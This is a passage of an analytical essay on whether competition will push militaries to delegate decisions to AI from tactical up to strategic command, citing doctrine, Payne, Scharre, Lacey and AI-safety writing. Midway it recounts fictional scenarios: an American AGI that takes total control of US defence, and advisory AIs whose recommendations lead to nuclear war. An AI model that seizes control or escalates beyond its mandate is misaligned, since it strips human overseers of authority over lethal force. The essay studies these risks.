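# AI decision-making from tactical to strategic command under competitive pressure

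## Levels of command and what it means for a machine to decide

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, guide drones and compare plans. People disagree about how much more armed forces will let AI do, and much of the disagreement is over two claims. The first is that rivals who gain an advantage from machine decisions will come under pressure to let machines make decisions at higher and higher levels of command, from the single engagement up to the conduct of the war. This spread is called upward delegation. The second, the tactical-first claim, is that machines will take over battlefield decisions before they take over the decisions of presidents and cabinets.

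Delegation in this sense means letting a machine make a decision, or letting it make one in effect because the human who approves it cannot assess it. (Armies also use the word when a general gives authority to a colonel, which is a different matter.)

Either claim could be true without the other. If armies let drones pick their own targets but governments refused to delegate anything higher, the tactical-first claim would be right and the prediction of upward delegation wrong. The reverse is also possible, because planning staffs work with documents, maps and databases, which software handles easily, whereas a machine that fights has to carry sensors, survive jamming and tell a soldier from a farmer. Headquarters might come to depend on machine-made plans that nobody there could check, and rivalry might then lead cabinets to do the same, while riflemen and pilots still chose their own targets.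 In that case, delegation would have moved up the chain of command without starting at the tactical level.

### The three levels of war

Military writers usually divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels. In a hypothetical war between two neighbouring states, an attack drone above a supply road has detected a fuel lorry and what may be an air-defence launcher, and it can attack only once. Choosing between them is a tactical decision, part of fighting an engagement. It takes seconds, and somebody will often know within minutes whether the attack worked.

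At the operational level, staffs plan and run campaigns. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes this level as the interface that turns strategic objectives into tactical action. A tactical commander has a specific task to accomplish, while an operational commander has several lines of effort that depend on one another. Reinforcing one may bring a local success and exhaust the force elsewhere, but waiting to save strength gives up initiative. For example, a headquarters might have enough missiles and aircraft for perhaps three hundred strikes in the coming week. It can strike air defences, so that its aircraft fly more safely next month, or bridges, to slow a column that threatens a town now. Even afterwards, it may be hard to say which was the better choice.

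The strategic level covers whether to fight, for what ends and with what limits. If the enemy's supplies arrive through a port in a third country, for example, the government decides whether to bomb that port and risk bringing another state into the war. There are few comparable cases to learn from, and the right answer depends partly on what the government wants from the war, so two well-informed ministers can disagree without either having made a mistake.

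The level describes the decision, not the size of its consequences. A tactical choice may widen the war if the supposed launcher turns out to be a bus full of the third country's citizens. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly warn that software that optimises for tactical gain may recommend escalation, meaning a more intense or wider conflict, because it gives too little weight to political consequences.

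The level of command is also not a reliable guide to how difficult a decision is. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examines military AI at all three levels and under conditions of certainty, risk and uncertainty. Risk usually means that the decision-maker knows the odds, and uncertainty that they don't. A high headquarters working out how many lorries it needs to move a known quantity of fuel is close to certainty, unlike a rifle section about to enter a house.

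Usage also varies. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024) use two levels in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* and class the allocation of resources across a campaign as strategic. Software that distributes the week's strikes would therefore be strategic in their scheme but operational in the three-level one. Their term "strategic autonomy" refers to a nation's or organisation's freedom to choose its own security goals, not to the autonomy of machines. Their framework assumes that humans make the high-level decisions and machines carry out assigned tasks, so it is not evidence that this division will last.

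### Command, mission command and the OODA loop

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control as a duly appointed commander directing assigned forces with the authority to do so. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on Australian doctrine, in which a commander holds responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to decide and lead. Control is narrower than command and concerns carrying out orders.

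Under mission command, a commander states the intent and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. The idea goes back to Prussian reforms after Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena. The reformers had concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond faster to threats and openings if they could act on what they saw. NATO has adopted mission command as its overarching philosophy, though practice differs a good deal between members. Because mission command already gives armies a model for delegating decisions within limits, people ask whether they could also delegate to a machine. Hepworth and colleagues checked the principles of mission command, such as trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, against what machines can do. For several, they answered "Yes and No", depending on the machine's role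 and its relation to the humans around it.

The OODA loop is a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described it in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of briefings that starts from air combat. A fighter that can gain and lose energy faster than its opponent can choose when to engage. Boyd generalised from this and argued that whoever runs through the cycle faster keeps changing the situation before the adversary has understood it, so the adversary's responses grow confused. He applied the loop to campaigns as well as single engagements, and his examples include American F-86s against MiG-15s in Korea and the German campaign of 1940. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* uses the loop as a general model and traces how AI influences each step.

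Boyd's own position was less simple than the argument for speed, and so for machines, that readers can easily take from the loop. Grant Hammond, who wrote the introduction to the published briefings, explains that rapidity for Boyd included knowing when to slow down, and quotes him as saying, "Machines do not fight wars. People fight wars."

### Degrees of machine involvement

A machine can take part in a decision without making it. The lowest degree of involvement is analysis. Software that merges sensor data into a single picture of the battlefield recommends nothing, as Hepworth and colleagues point out, although it influences commanders as any information does. Ukraine uses AI to process more than 50,000 raw video feeds from the front each month, according to Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*.

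The next degree is recommendation, in which the machine proposes actions and a human "in the loop" must approve each one. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, for example, combine intelligence from several sources and recommend targets for human approval. A decision support system is software that analyses a situation or recommends action while a human formally decides.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate how such a system might work. Analysts ask it to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a list with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system matches aircraft with munitions. New intelligence then suggests that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the forces already on station,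 and the system returns a revised course of action, the military term for a candidate plan, with a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer weigh that against the chance that the target escapes.

A human authorises the strike in this account, but the software has already ranked the sites and paired weapons with them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Whether this amounts to delegation depends on whether the people approving the strike can assess what they see. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is part of that question.

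Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. They also quote the American admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Both statements can be true, because the final decision is only one of the many judgements that go into a strike. The staffing figure doesn't show how many of the other judgements the software now makes or how many the 20 people can check.

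A machine can go beyond recommending and select and attack targets itself. A human is "on the loop" if they watch and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if they have no part once the system has started. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches a human in the loop to the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous", on the loop to "operator-supervised", and out of the loop to "autonomous", which describes weapons that need no further intervention after activation. Autonomous weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself. Ukrainian intelligence has also described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous.

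The same hardware can operate at different degrees of autonomy. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target, which is a human in the loop. The degree of autonomy depends as much on rules and habits as on engineering, and an army can change its rules quickly.

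The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning differs between weapons and circumstances. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement. A year later, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* carried a statement that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Such assurances are poor evidence of how autonomously a system actually operates.

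The directive also excludes non-weapon systems, so it does not cover decision support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that merges data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

The table combines the levels with the degrees. Entries in italics are hypothetical.

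| | Analysis | Recommendation (human in the loop) | Action, human on the loop | Action, human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | *Estimate of how a third country would react to an attack on its port* | *Advice on whether to widen the war* | *Software orders retaliation unless leaders stop it* | *Software orders retaliation by itself* |
| **Operational** | Merged picture of a whole theatre | *Ranked plans for the week's strikes* | *Software reassigns strikes unless headquarters objects* | *Software runs the week's strikes alone* |
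| **Tactical** | Sorting of Ukrainian front-line video | Gospel and Lavender nominate a target | Altius drone, as marketed | Harpy drone attacks a radar |

The two right-hand columns are delegation at any level. A recommendation also becomes delegation when the human approving it cannot assess it, but analysis alone does not, because it proposes nothing to approve. Upward delegation therefore means that delegation spreads to higher rows, which the presence of AI there does not establish by itself. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* finds that commanders want help from AI especially at the operational level, where they must absorb a lot of information quickly. They want the kinds of help in the two left-hand columns, which is consistent with the tactical-first claim as long as they can still judge the advice. A fair test of the claim compares delegation across levels.

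### Machines moving up and leaders reaching down

When software takes over distributing the week's strikes from a headquarters staff, a decision at a higher level of command has been delegated to a machine. When a general watches a drone's video from hundreds of kilometres away and personally picks the launcher, technology has also changed who decides, but the decision has moved from a junior human to a senior one. This is centralisation rather than delegation to a machine, and it can happen without any AI.

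The degree of centralisation and the degree of delegation to machines are easy to confuse because the same networks and sensors serve both. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes AI as reshaping the balance between centralised and decentralised command, and Hepworth and colleagues see the growing volume of data pushing armies towards decentralisation. Neither trend determines how much machines decide. A general who approves targets from a machine's ranking that nobody in the room can check has centralised the choice while also delegating it to the machine, and the choice is still tactical.

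The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne and others who expect upward delegation argue that rivals who gain from machine decisions at one level will feel compelled to seek the same gain at the next. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) already sees military competition centring on control of the "decision-space itself". Supporters of the tactical-first claim expect machines to take over first where decisions are fast, frequent and easy to score. Sceptics of machine strategy hold that choosing ends and limits in war requires human judgement, which speed and data cannot replace. Others think governments can keep the highest decisions for people however capable machines become, not least because senior leaders like to hold control themselves.

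## The case that competition pushes machines up the chain of command

The argument that competition will push machines up the chain of command starts from speed. Machines decide faster than people, but a machine that has to wait for someone's approval loses part of that advantage. If a rival lets its machines act without approval, they will move and shoot first, and a force that still checks every decision must stop checking or lose. Many of the people who predict that armed forces will respond this way dislike the prospect, and some propose treaties or technical limits to prevent it.

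### What checking costs

British officers have long complained about the "long screwdriver", their term for a distant commander or minister meddling in a small action on the ground. In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015), Kenneth Payne expected AI to shift control back to the front, because machines there would soon be making decisions too quickly for senior command to follow. Asking a superior takes time, the message may arrive distorted, and the enemy can exploit the link. A person in the loop could correct the machine's mistakes, but waiting for that person gives up the speed that made the machine attractive.

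Payne thought the delay was sometimes worthwhile, since losing a robot is better than killing the wrong people. But against enemies whose machines also respond quickly and by themselves, he wrote, "pausing for reflection and higher guidance is a poor strategy". He also did not expect a ban on autonomous weapons to help, because adversaries were unlikely to cooperate and the technology was changing too fast for anyone to agree on enforceable definitions.

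In *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?* (2018), Payne explained why even a short delay might matter. Small advantages in the speed and accuracy of decisions can turn into dominance on the battlefield, so the second-best algorithm may be worth little. A crude nuclear arsenal, by contrast, can still deter a state with a much better one. States also face a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Payne concluded that this dilemma, together with the tactical rewards of fast automated decisions, makes it "problematic" to keep a person in the loop or even on it. He expected the first military AIs to be tactical, but he thought speed would also affect how wars start, because automatic responses to fast-moving threats could begin hostilities that nobody had intended.

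The claim that a small edge is decisive is most convincing where two opponents compete directly for the same thing, as in a dogfight. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recounts that an AI agent beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in virtual dogfights in 2020. But the outcome of a campaign also depends on ammunition, terrain, allies and numbers. Payne predicted that better AI would comprehensively defeat worse AI "other things being equal", a condition that a long war seldom meets.

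### Rivals who stop checking

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has done much to spread the idea of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre quotes Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college, who expected that humans would eventually have to hand most decisions to "highly intelligent machines". The retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain call a similar future "hyperwar". Officers in each country can therefore cite the other's writings as a reason to prepare.

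These writings do not show that China has decided to drop human oversight. In CNAS (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania attributes the singularity idea to "certain" Chinese military thinkers. She suggests that China's armed forces could be more willing to take humans out of the loop to gain an advantage, but that they also value human-machine collaboration and probably worry about keeping control.

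However, the suspicion alone is enough for the argument. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make worse but faster decisions. Scharre repeated the question in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He described an arms race in speed, in which militaries automate even when uncomfortable about it because they have to keep up.

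Scharre expects the race to start from exceptions armed forces have already made. Since at least the 1980s, some air and missile defences have had an automatic mode because a crew cannot react in time to several missiles at once. He thinks such automation could spread over several decades until swarms of drones fight each other along a whole front while humans watch like a coach at the side of a pitch. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) says the interview explains why we are "hurtling toward" this point, but Scharre is more cautious, and in *Hyperwar* he put battlefield-wide swarming "decades away, if at all".

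James Lacey, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, expects it much sooner. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he writes that any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose. His prediction assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as models that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, though he thinks an AI specialised for war would be enough. Once both sides have such systems, he expects the enemy to shatter a force as soon as a human slows its machines.

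Lacey also describes how machines would command at every level. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 drones attacking the first, a tactical agent reassigns some of the rest. If the enemy destroys the whole swarm, a higher agent sends drones from elsewhere. If losses in the Taiwan Strait grow too heavy, operational agents may move forces in from other regions or abandon operations in the strait altogether. In a war over Taiwan, abandoning those operations would come close to giving up the war's aim, so it is hard to regard that decision as merely operational.

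Lacey reserves two tasks for people. They decide whether to start the war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. They also write the commander's intent, the "last order" of his title, which he expects to run to tens of thousands of pages and to guide the machines until the war ends.

Strategy would be less firmly in human hands than Lacey suggests. He wants defences to respond without authorisation if the enemy attacks first, so a machine would have to judge whether an attack has begun, and it could respond to a false alarm. He also expects teams of humans and AIs to write the intent, with thousands of simulations producing the options that staff officers see. If the plan is too long for the commander to check before signing, part of it has been left to the AI.

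Lacey's concessions also weaken the claim that the slower side loses. He accepts that AGI may be brittle outside its training data. He also accepts that the loser of the opening exchange may refuse to give up, or that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either has won. Soldiers would then have to fight on the ground. In that case, a force that kept people in charge might lose the first battles and still win the war.

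### Why the pressure should move upwards

Faster drones might indirectly give people a reason to automate a headquarters or a cabinet. The usual explanation is that speeding up one step leaves the slower steps above it as the bottleneck.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a strike on an enemy missile launcher takes an hour from detection to impact. Tactical work, such as identifying the launcher and aiming, takes 10 minutes. A headquarters needs 30 minutes to find an aircraft and check the strike against other operations, and political clearance takes 20 minutes.

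| Minutes per strike | Tactical work | Headquarters | Political clearance | Total | Political share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| Tactical work ten times faster | 1 | 30 | 20 | 51 | 39% |
| Headquarters ten times faster too | 1 | 3 | 20 | 24 | 83% |
| All three ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 33% |

Making the tactical work ten times faster saves nine minutes, or 15% of the total. The humans above it then account for 50 of the remaining 51 minutes, or 98%. A commander who wants faster strikes can gain almost nothing more at the tactical level and will look at headquarters next. Making headquarters ten times faster cuts the total to 24 minutes, and political clearance takes up 83% of that.

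The incentive to remove the politicians grows once software has taken over the lower steps, even though the politicians take no longer than before. Cutting clearance from 20 minutes to two always saves 18 minutes. If people still do everything else, the cycle falls from 60 minutes to 42, which makes the force about 1.4 times as fast. If software already does the lower steps, the cycle falls from 24 minutes to six, which makes the force four times as fast.

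This reasoning fails for decisions that are not steps in the cycle. A government decides whether to fight, or whether to bomb a port in a third country, once or a few times in a campaign. Strikes on launchers can continue while the cabinet spends three days arguing about the port, so a machine that settled the question in a second would not speed them up. A minister can also remove the 20-minute delay without using a machine, by approving a whole class of targets in advance. The bottleneck argument therefore gives a good reason to expect pressure to use machines in headquarters and in clearing individual strikes, but no reason to expect machines to choose a war's aims.

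Scharre describes another way machines could move up the chain of command. Armies have squads, platoons, companies and so on because one person can direct only a few subordinates, and each level usually combines three to five units from the level below. Software that can coordinate thousands of drones does not need those layers, and may work better without them. It would then decide where to concentrate effort across a whole front, which is the work of an operational headquarters. Scharre argues that if this won battles, other armed forces could have to copy it to survive. The people who had chosen to start a war might then find that they could not limit it or stop it when they wanted. The machines' lower-level choices would have settled a strategic decision that no cabinet had handed over to them.

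Speed matters more for retaliation than for any other strategic decision, because the enemy's attack determines how long leaders have to respond. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a story in which a new weapon leaves so little warning of an attack that military leaders let AI control more and more of their response. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. A false alarm then sets off automatic retaliation on both sides. The paper cites MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency system revealed by a 2014 leak, as a real sign of willingness to automate retaliation. The agency was developing it to block cyberattacks automatically, and there was a suggestion that it might later strike back by itself.

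The same paper describes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. His case shows how little time a government may have to decide, but it is also one of the best arguments for having a person make that judgment.

### Advice that nobody has time to question

Leaders could also delegate strategic decisions by following advice they cannot assess. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), written by three serving US officers, illustrates this with an imagined war between the United States and China in May 2024, in which people approve every attack.

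In the story, both countries have "strategic AI" that combines intelligence, social media and economic data and recommends what to do. The Americans bring in their newest system, EARS, before testing is finished, because the threat seems urgent and earlier versions worked well. Neither EARS nor its Chinese counterpart, AMAS, can authorise lethal force, but China lets AMAS start non-lethal preparations by itself, including logistics, cyber operations and satellite manoeuvres.

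At 4:35 one morning a Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship carrying secret weapons equipment, and the Chinese ship sinks. A US carrier group enters the region ten minutes later. EARS detects Chinese systems activating, assesses that China may be about to attack, and recommends a show of force, which American leaders order at 5:15. AMAS classifies the order as preparation for an American strike and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders agree at 5:20. Seven seconds later EARS warns that missiles will reach the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike, and by 6:24 millions of people are dead.

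The leaders in this story are formally in the loop throughout. Price and colleagues compare the leaders' trust in the machines to that of a driver who follows a map application because it is usually right, without knowing how it found the route. With minutes to act and no way to examine the machines' reasoning, the leaders have in effect delegated their decisions, even though neither country uses fully autonomous weapons. If events like these are plausible, competition could lead to delegation at the strategic level before it is complete at the tactical level, contrary to the tactical-first claim.

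Price and colleagues also ask why leaders would keep using such systems once they knew the danger. They point to trading algorithms, which occasionally cause a crash but give most firms an advantage most of the time, and ask, "Who is going to give them up first?" They also imagine generals explaining to Congress that they lost a battle because their own AI, as capable as the enemy's, was still being tested. In the story, the two governments shut down EARS and AMAS after the war, but almost every country ends up with something similar.

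A story can show that such a war is conceivable, but not that it is likely. This one also depends on a design choice, which is that neither system recommends contacting the other side. Price and colleagues think contact would probably have prevented the war. They suggest international rules against AI even recommending a strategic attack, and automatic delays before each step of escalation. Yet they call it "unthinkable" for the United States to leave this technology to China and Russia. Even after describing how the race could kill millions, they want their own country at the front of it, which is some evidence for the pressure they describe.

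### The same argument in AI safety

Writers on AI safety apply the argument to society as a whole, including war. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) expect employers to automate tasks because machines will do them better and more cheaply. Autonomous systems then make more and more of the decisions, and humans have fewer chances to intervene in time. They also note that outside constraints on an AGI make it less useful to its owners, and they doubt that everyone would impose them. Payne's point about the disadvantage of checking is a military version of this argument about constraints.

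*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) attributes the trend to natural selection, which can operate wherever things differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. Armed forces differ in how much they let machines decide, and they copy methods that win. Delegation could therefore spread even if no government adopted it as a policy.

Selection needs many trials, though, and the higher levels of command get few. Drone units can learn from every day of fighting, whereas a government may face one major war in a generation. In a 2018 article, Payne similarly observes that strategic crises are rare and unlike one another, which limits the pressure to be efficient and lets old habits survive, such as pilots' preference for crewed aircraft. If so, competition should weed out slow human decisions much less reliably in cabinets than in drone units.

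*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have reliably served human interests only because they could not thrive without human participation. It predicts that once machines are more competitive, decision-makers at all levels will come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and people can lose their influence without any machine trying to take it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies this to armed forces, arguing that military leaders who compare human-controlled capabilities with AI will "inevitably conclude" that AI should replace the humans, and that operations will then become too complex for meaningful oversight. "Inevitably" goes too far, since leaders who value control as well as speed and cost could reasonably conclude otherwise.

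*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. The military version of the argument requires a weaker assumption. In the strike example, each step became worth automating once software could do it ten times faster, regardless of any later progress in AI.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes another objection that applies more directly. It reduces the general case to a few premises, including that AI will become much better than people at making decisions and will therefore get most decisions "where competence matters". The main counterargument it gives is that owning vastly superior software does not generally make people powerless. A general whose software plans supply convoys better than any officer could is still in command, provided the general can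 tell whether the plan serves its purpose.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows the conditions under which competing states would abandon restraint. Two states each choose whether to keep humans in charge of some type of decision or delegate it to machines. If both keep humans in charge, each scores 0. A state that delegates alone gains an advantage, *a*, but loses *c*, the expected harm from accidents. Its rival loses *b* by being left behind. If both delegate, their advantages cancel out and each still loses *c*. The numbers below are invented to illustrate two possibilities.

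| | Score | Tactical example (*a* = 2, *b* = 2, *c* = 0.5) | Strategic example (*a* = 1, *b* = 3, *c* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep humans | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One delegates alone | *a* − *c* for it, −*b* for its rival | 1.5 and −2 | −1 and −3 |
| Both delegate | −*c* each | −0.5 each | −2 each |

In the tactical example, a state does better by delegating, whether or not its rival does. Delegating raises its score from 0 to 1.5 if the rival keeps humans in charge, and from −2 to −0.5 if the rival also delegates. Both states therefore delegate and score −0.5, although both would have scored 0 if they had kept humans in charge. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Payne and Lacey describe.

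The strategic example assumes that accidents do more harm, because a mistake could start a war, that delegating first brings a smaller advantage, and that being left behind is worse. If its rival keeps human decision-makers, a state now does better to keep them too, since delegating alone scores −1 rather than 0. If the rival delegates, delegating as well scores −2 and holding back scores −3. With these numbers, each state should delegate only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. There are two stable outcomes, one in which neither state delegates and a much worse one in which both do.

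Fear alone can lead top commanders to delegate decisions to machines, even when nobody wants to go first. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, describes an extreme fictional case in which the machine itself creates the fear. An American AGI insists that only it can stop a Chinese AGI from destroying the free world, and it takes total control of US defence in May 2030. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI judges the threat nearly certain and attacks.

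More reliable machines would increase the pressure to delegate. If the expected loss from accidents in the strategic example fell from 2 to 1.2, a state should delegate if it saw more than a 10% chance that its rival would. If the loss fell below 1, the strategic game would become a prisoner's dilemma like the tactical one, though mutual delegation would also do less harm by then.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives a starker example, in which leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they believed that holding back meant a 99% chance of losing a war. The comparison leaves out their chance of losing the war even if they delegate to AI. If the rival has delegated too, that chance might still be 50%, in addition to the 10% risk of losing control. The 99% figure also assumes that holding back makes defeat almost certain, which is most of what the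 argument is meant to prove.

The game greatly simplifies the choice governments face. Its two states are identical, choose once and simultaneously, cannot check on each other, and must delegate a decision completely or not at all. Real governments can delegate a little, see what happens and change their minds.

The assumption that the delegating state bears the losses from accidents matters more, because an accidental war would hurt both sides. Suppose half of the strategic accident loss of 2 fell on the rival. A state that delegated alone would then gain 1 and lose 1, so it would be no worse off for going first. If more than half fell on the rival, delegating would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The strategic example therefore understates the incentive to delegate if governments ignore the harm their accidents do to others.

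*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep human control of their military systems. In both examples, a state gains when its rival keeps humans in charge, so it has a reason to ask. With the tactical numbers, however, each side would also gain by secretly breaking an agreement, so the agreement would need inspections and penalties. With the strategic numbers, each side would rather keep the agreement as long as it believed the other was keeping it too, so convincing evidence that the rival still had people in charge could be enough.

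## Why tactical decisions are expected to be automated first

Competition may push armed forces to delegate decisions to AI without determining which decisions they delegate first. In 2018, Payne expected tactical decisions to go first, largely because of how machines learn. A learning machine needs data and a reward function, a rule that scores its results so that it can improve. Payne thought both would be more ambiguous for strategic decisions. He also called the AI of the time "narrow and brittle", meaning good at the task it had learned and bad at anything else. He thought narrow systems would probably outperform more general ones in their own fields for a long time, so he concluded that the first military AIs would be tactical specialists.

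He thought leaders might consult AI on strategy as an "oracle" that could test accepted wisdom and would be free of groupthink and excessive optimism, though he expected it to have serious shortcomings for a long time. He predicted that machines would act at the tactical level but mostly advise at the strategic one.

### How the reasons work

In a bounded task, only certain things can happen and the machine has only certain responses. Software that steers a drone onto a lorry has to cope with trees, smoke and a moving target, but not with the possibility that the lorry's owner might change sides. In *Warbots* (War on the Rocks, 2021), a review of Payne's book *I, Warbot*, Emma Salisbury recalls that early AI programs could move blocks around in tiny artificial worlds but often floundered in real ones. Later programs beat the best human players at chess and Go, but a chess program was useless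 at Go. Salisbury thinks it is impossible to code every strategic eventuality into a program. In *Minds Make Strategy* (2021), Payne wrote that AI could predict developments in "toy universes" such as poker, but was worse at judging intentions in strategy because it made no attempt to understand other minds.

The machine also needs a measurable goal. A missile either hits the ship or misses it, but Payne said that people at war "often don't know what they want" until the shooting has started. He asked whether a machine should pursue what its leaders wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want later. A government that goes to war to recover an island might, after heavy losses, mainly want a way out that avoids humiliation, but a machine still set to recover the island would keep fighting.

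A clear measure of success is of little use without many trials. Suppose one version of an anti-drone gun's software hits 90% of its targets and another hits 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need about 430 shots with each version. They can fire some of these on a test range and simulate the rest, because they understand the physics of a drone's flight. A simulator of a foreign cabinet would contain only its programmers' theories about that cabinet, and wars are too rare to provide enough evidence to correct those theories.

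Some tactical decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them. Breaking Defense reported that Mike Murray, the general in charge of US Army Futures Command, had stood at a mapboard with a lawyer beside him throughout his career. He warned that against long-range missiles and swarming robots, "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard". When nobody can respond in time, there is a reason to automate a decision even if the machine is no better than a human, as long as its decision is better than none.

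Jamming has a similar effect, because a pilot who steers a drone by video loses control of it when the enemy blocks the signal. According to UnHerd, this is one reason armed forces are investing in drones that select and attack targets without human control. Alex Hillman, a US Air Force captain, argued in a 2020 commentary for C4ISRNET that software on computers at the front would let units keep following a common logic when communications failed. He thought tactical AI was "right around the corner" but that machines were a long way from orchestrating campaigns. Jamming puts less pressure on strategic decisions, because a cabinet usually has several ways of reaching its forces and can often wait while engineers repair a line.

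Tactical errors also tend to do less damage. A commander can limit the harm a machine does by restricting its ammunition, the area it covers and the hours it operates. A force that suffers only small losses can also find a fault and fix it before the next engagement. However, a thousand drones running the same program can all make the same mistake at once, so a software error may do much more damage than one drone could.

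The last reason is that tactical decisions have clearer legal authority. Before a battle, superiors issue rules of engagement, which state whom a unit may attack and under what conditions. A machine that follows those rules acts with the permission of an identifiable commander, and investigators can later compare its actions with the rules. A head of government deciding whether to go to war can consult a constitution and international law, but both leave much more open to dispute. Clear authority doesn't guarantee clear instructions, though. Payne pointed out that people in combat often leave conflicts between moral principles unresolved and work out afterwards what was right, which nobody can do when writing a machine's rules in advance.

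### Intercepting a missile and answering a blockade

Tactical and strategic decisions can be very different. For example, how to respond when a warship detects an incoming missile is a tactical decision, while what an island's government should do when an enemy navy begins to blockade the island is a strategic one.

| | Intercepting a missile | Answering a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Track an object, identify it, choose an interceptor and fire | Anything from a protest to convoys, sanctions, a bargain or war |
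| **Goal** | Keep the missile from hitting the ship | Feed the island, keep allies and avoid a wider war, which may conflict |
| **Data and simulation** | Many test firings and a great many simulated ones | A few past blockades with different leaders and stakes |
| **Time** | About 75 seconds | Days or weeks |
| **Communications** | The enemy may be jamming the ship | The government can usually reach its admirals, and often the enemy |
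| **Loss from one error** | An interceptor, the ship or, at worst, an airliner | The island, or a war that nobody needed |
| **Legal authority** | Self-defence and existing rules of engagement | Leaders, legislators and allies may all claim a say |

The 75-second figure is for a missile that flies at about the speed of sound and comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away. Leaders had much longer in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union had to answer an American naval blockade. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, puts the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's committee at 43 hours.

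All seven reasons favour a machine for the missile decision and a person for the blockade. Horowitz told ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. But the missile and the blockade are extremes, and the level of command is only a rough guide to how well a decision suits a machine. Even in a blockade, forecasting when the island's fuel will run out is a bounded task, and the forecast can be checked within weeks.

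### The two ladders

A framework from business research helps place decisions that fall between the tactical and the strategic. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introductory essay to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, describes one ladder for the depth of reasoning a task demands and another for how much discretion an organisation gives a machine.

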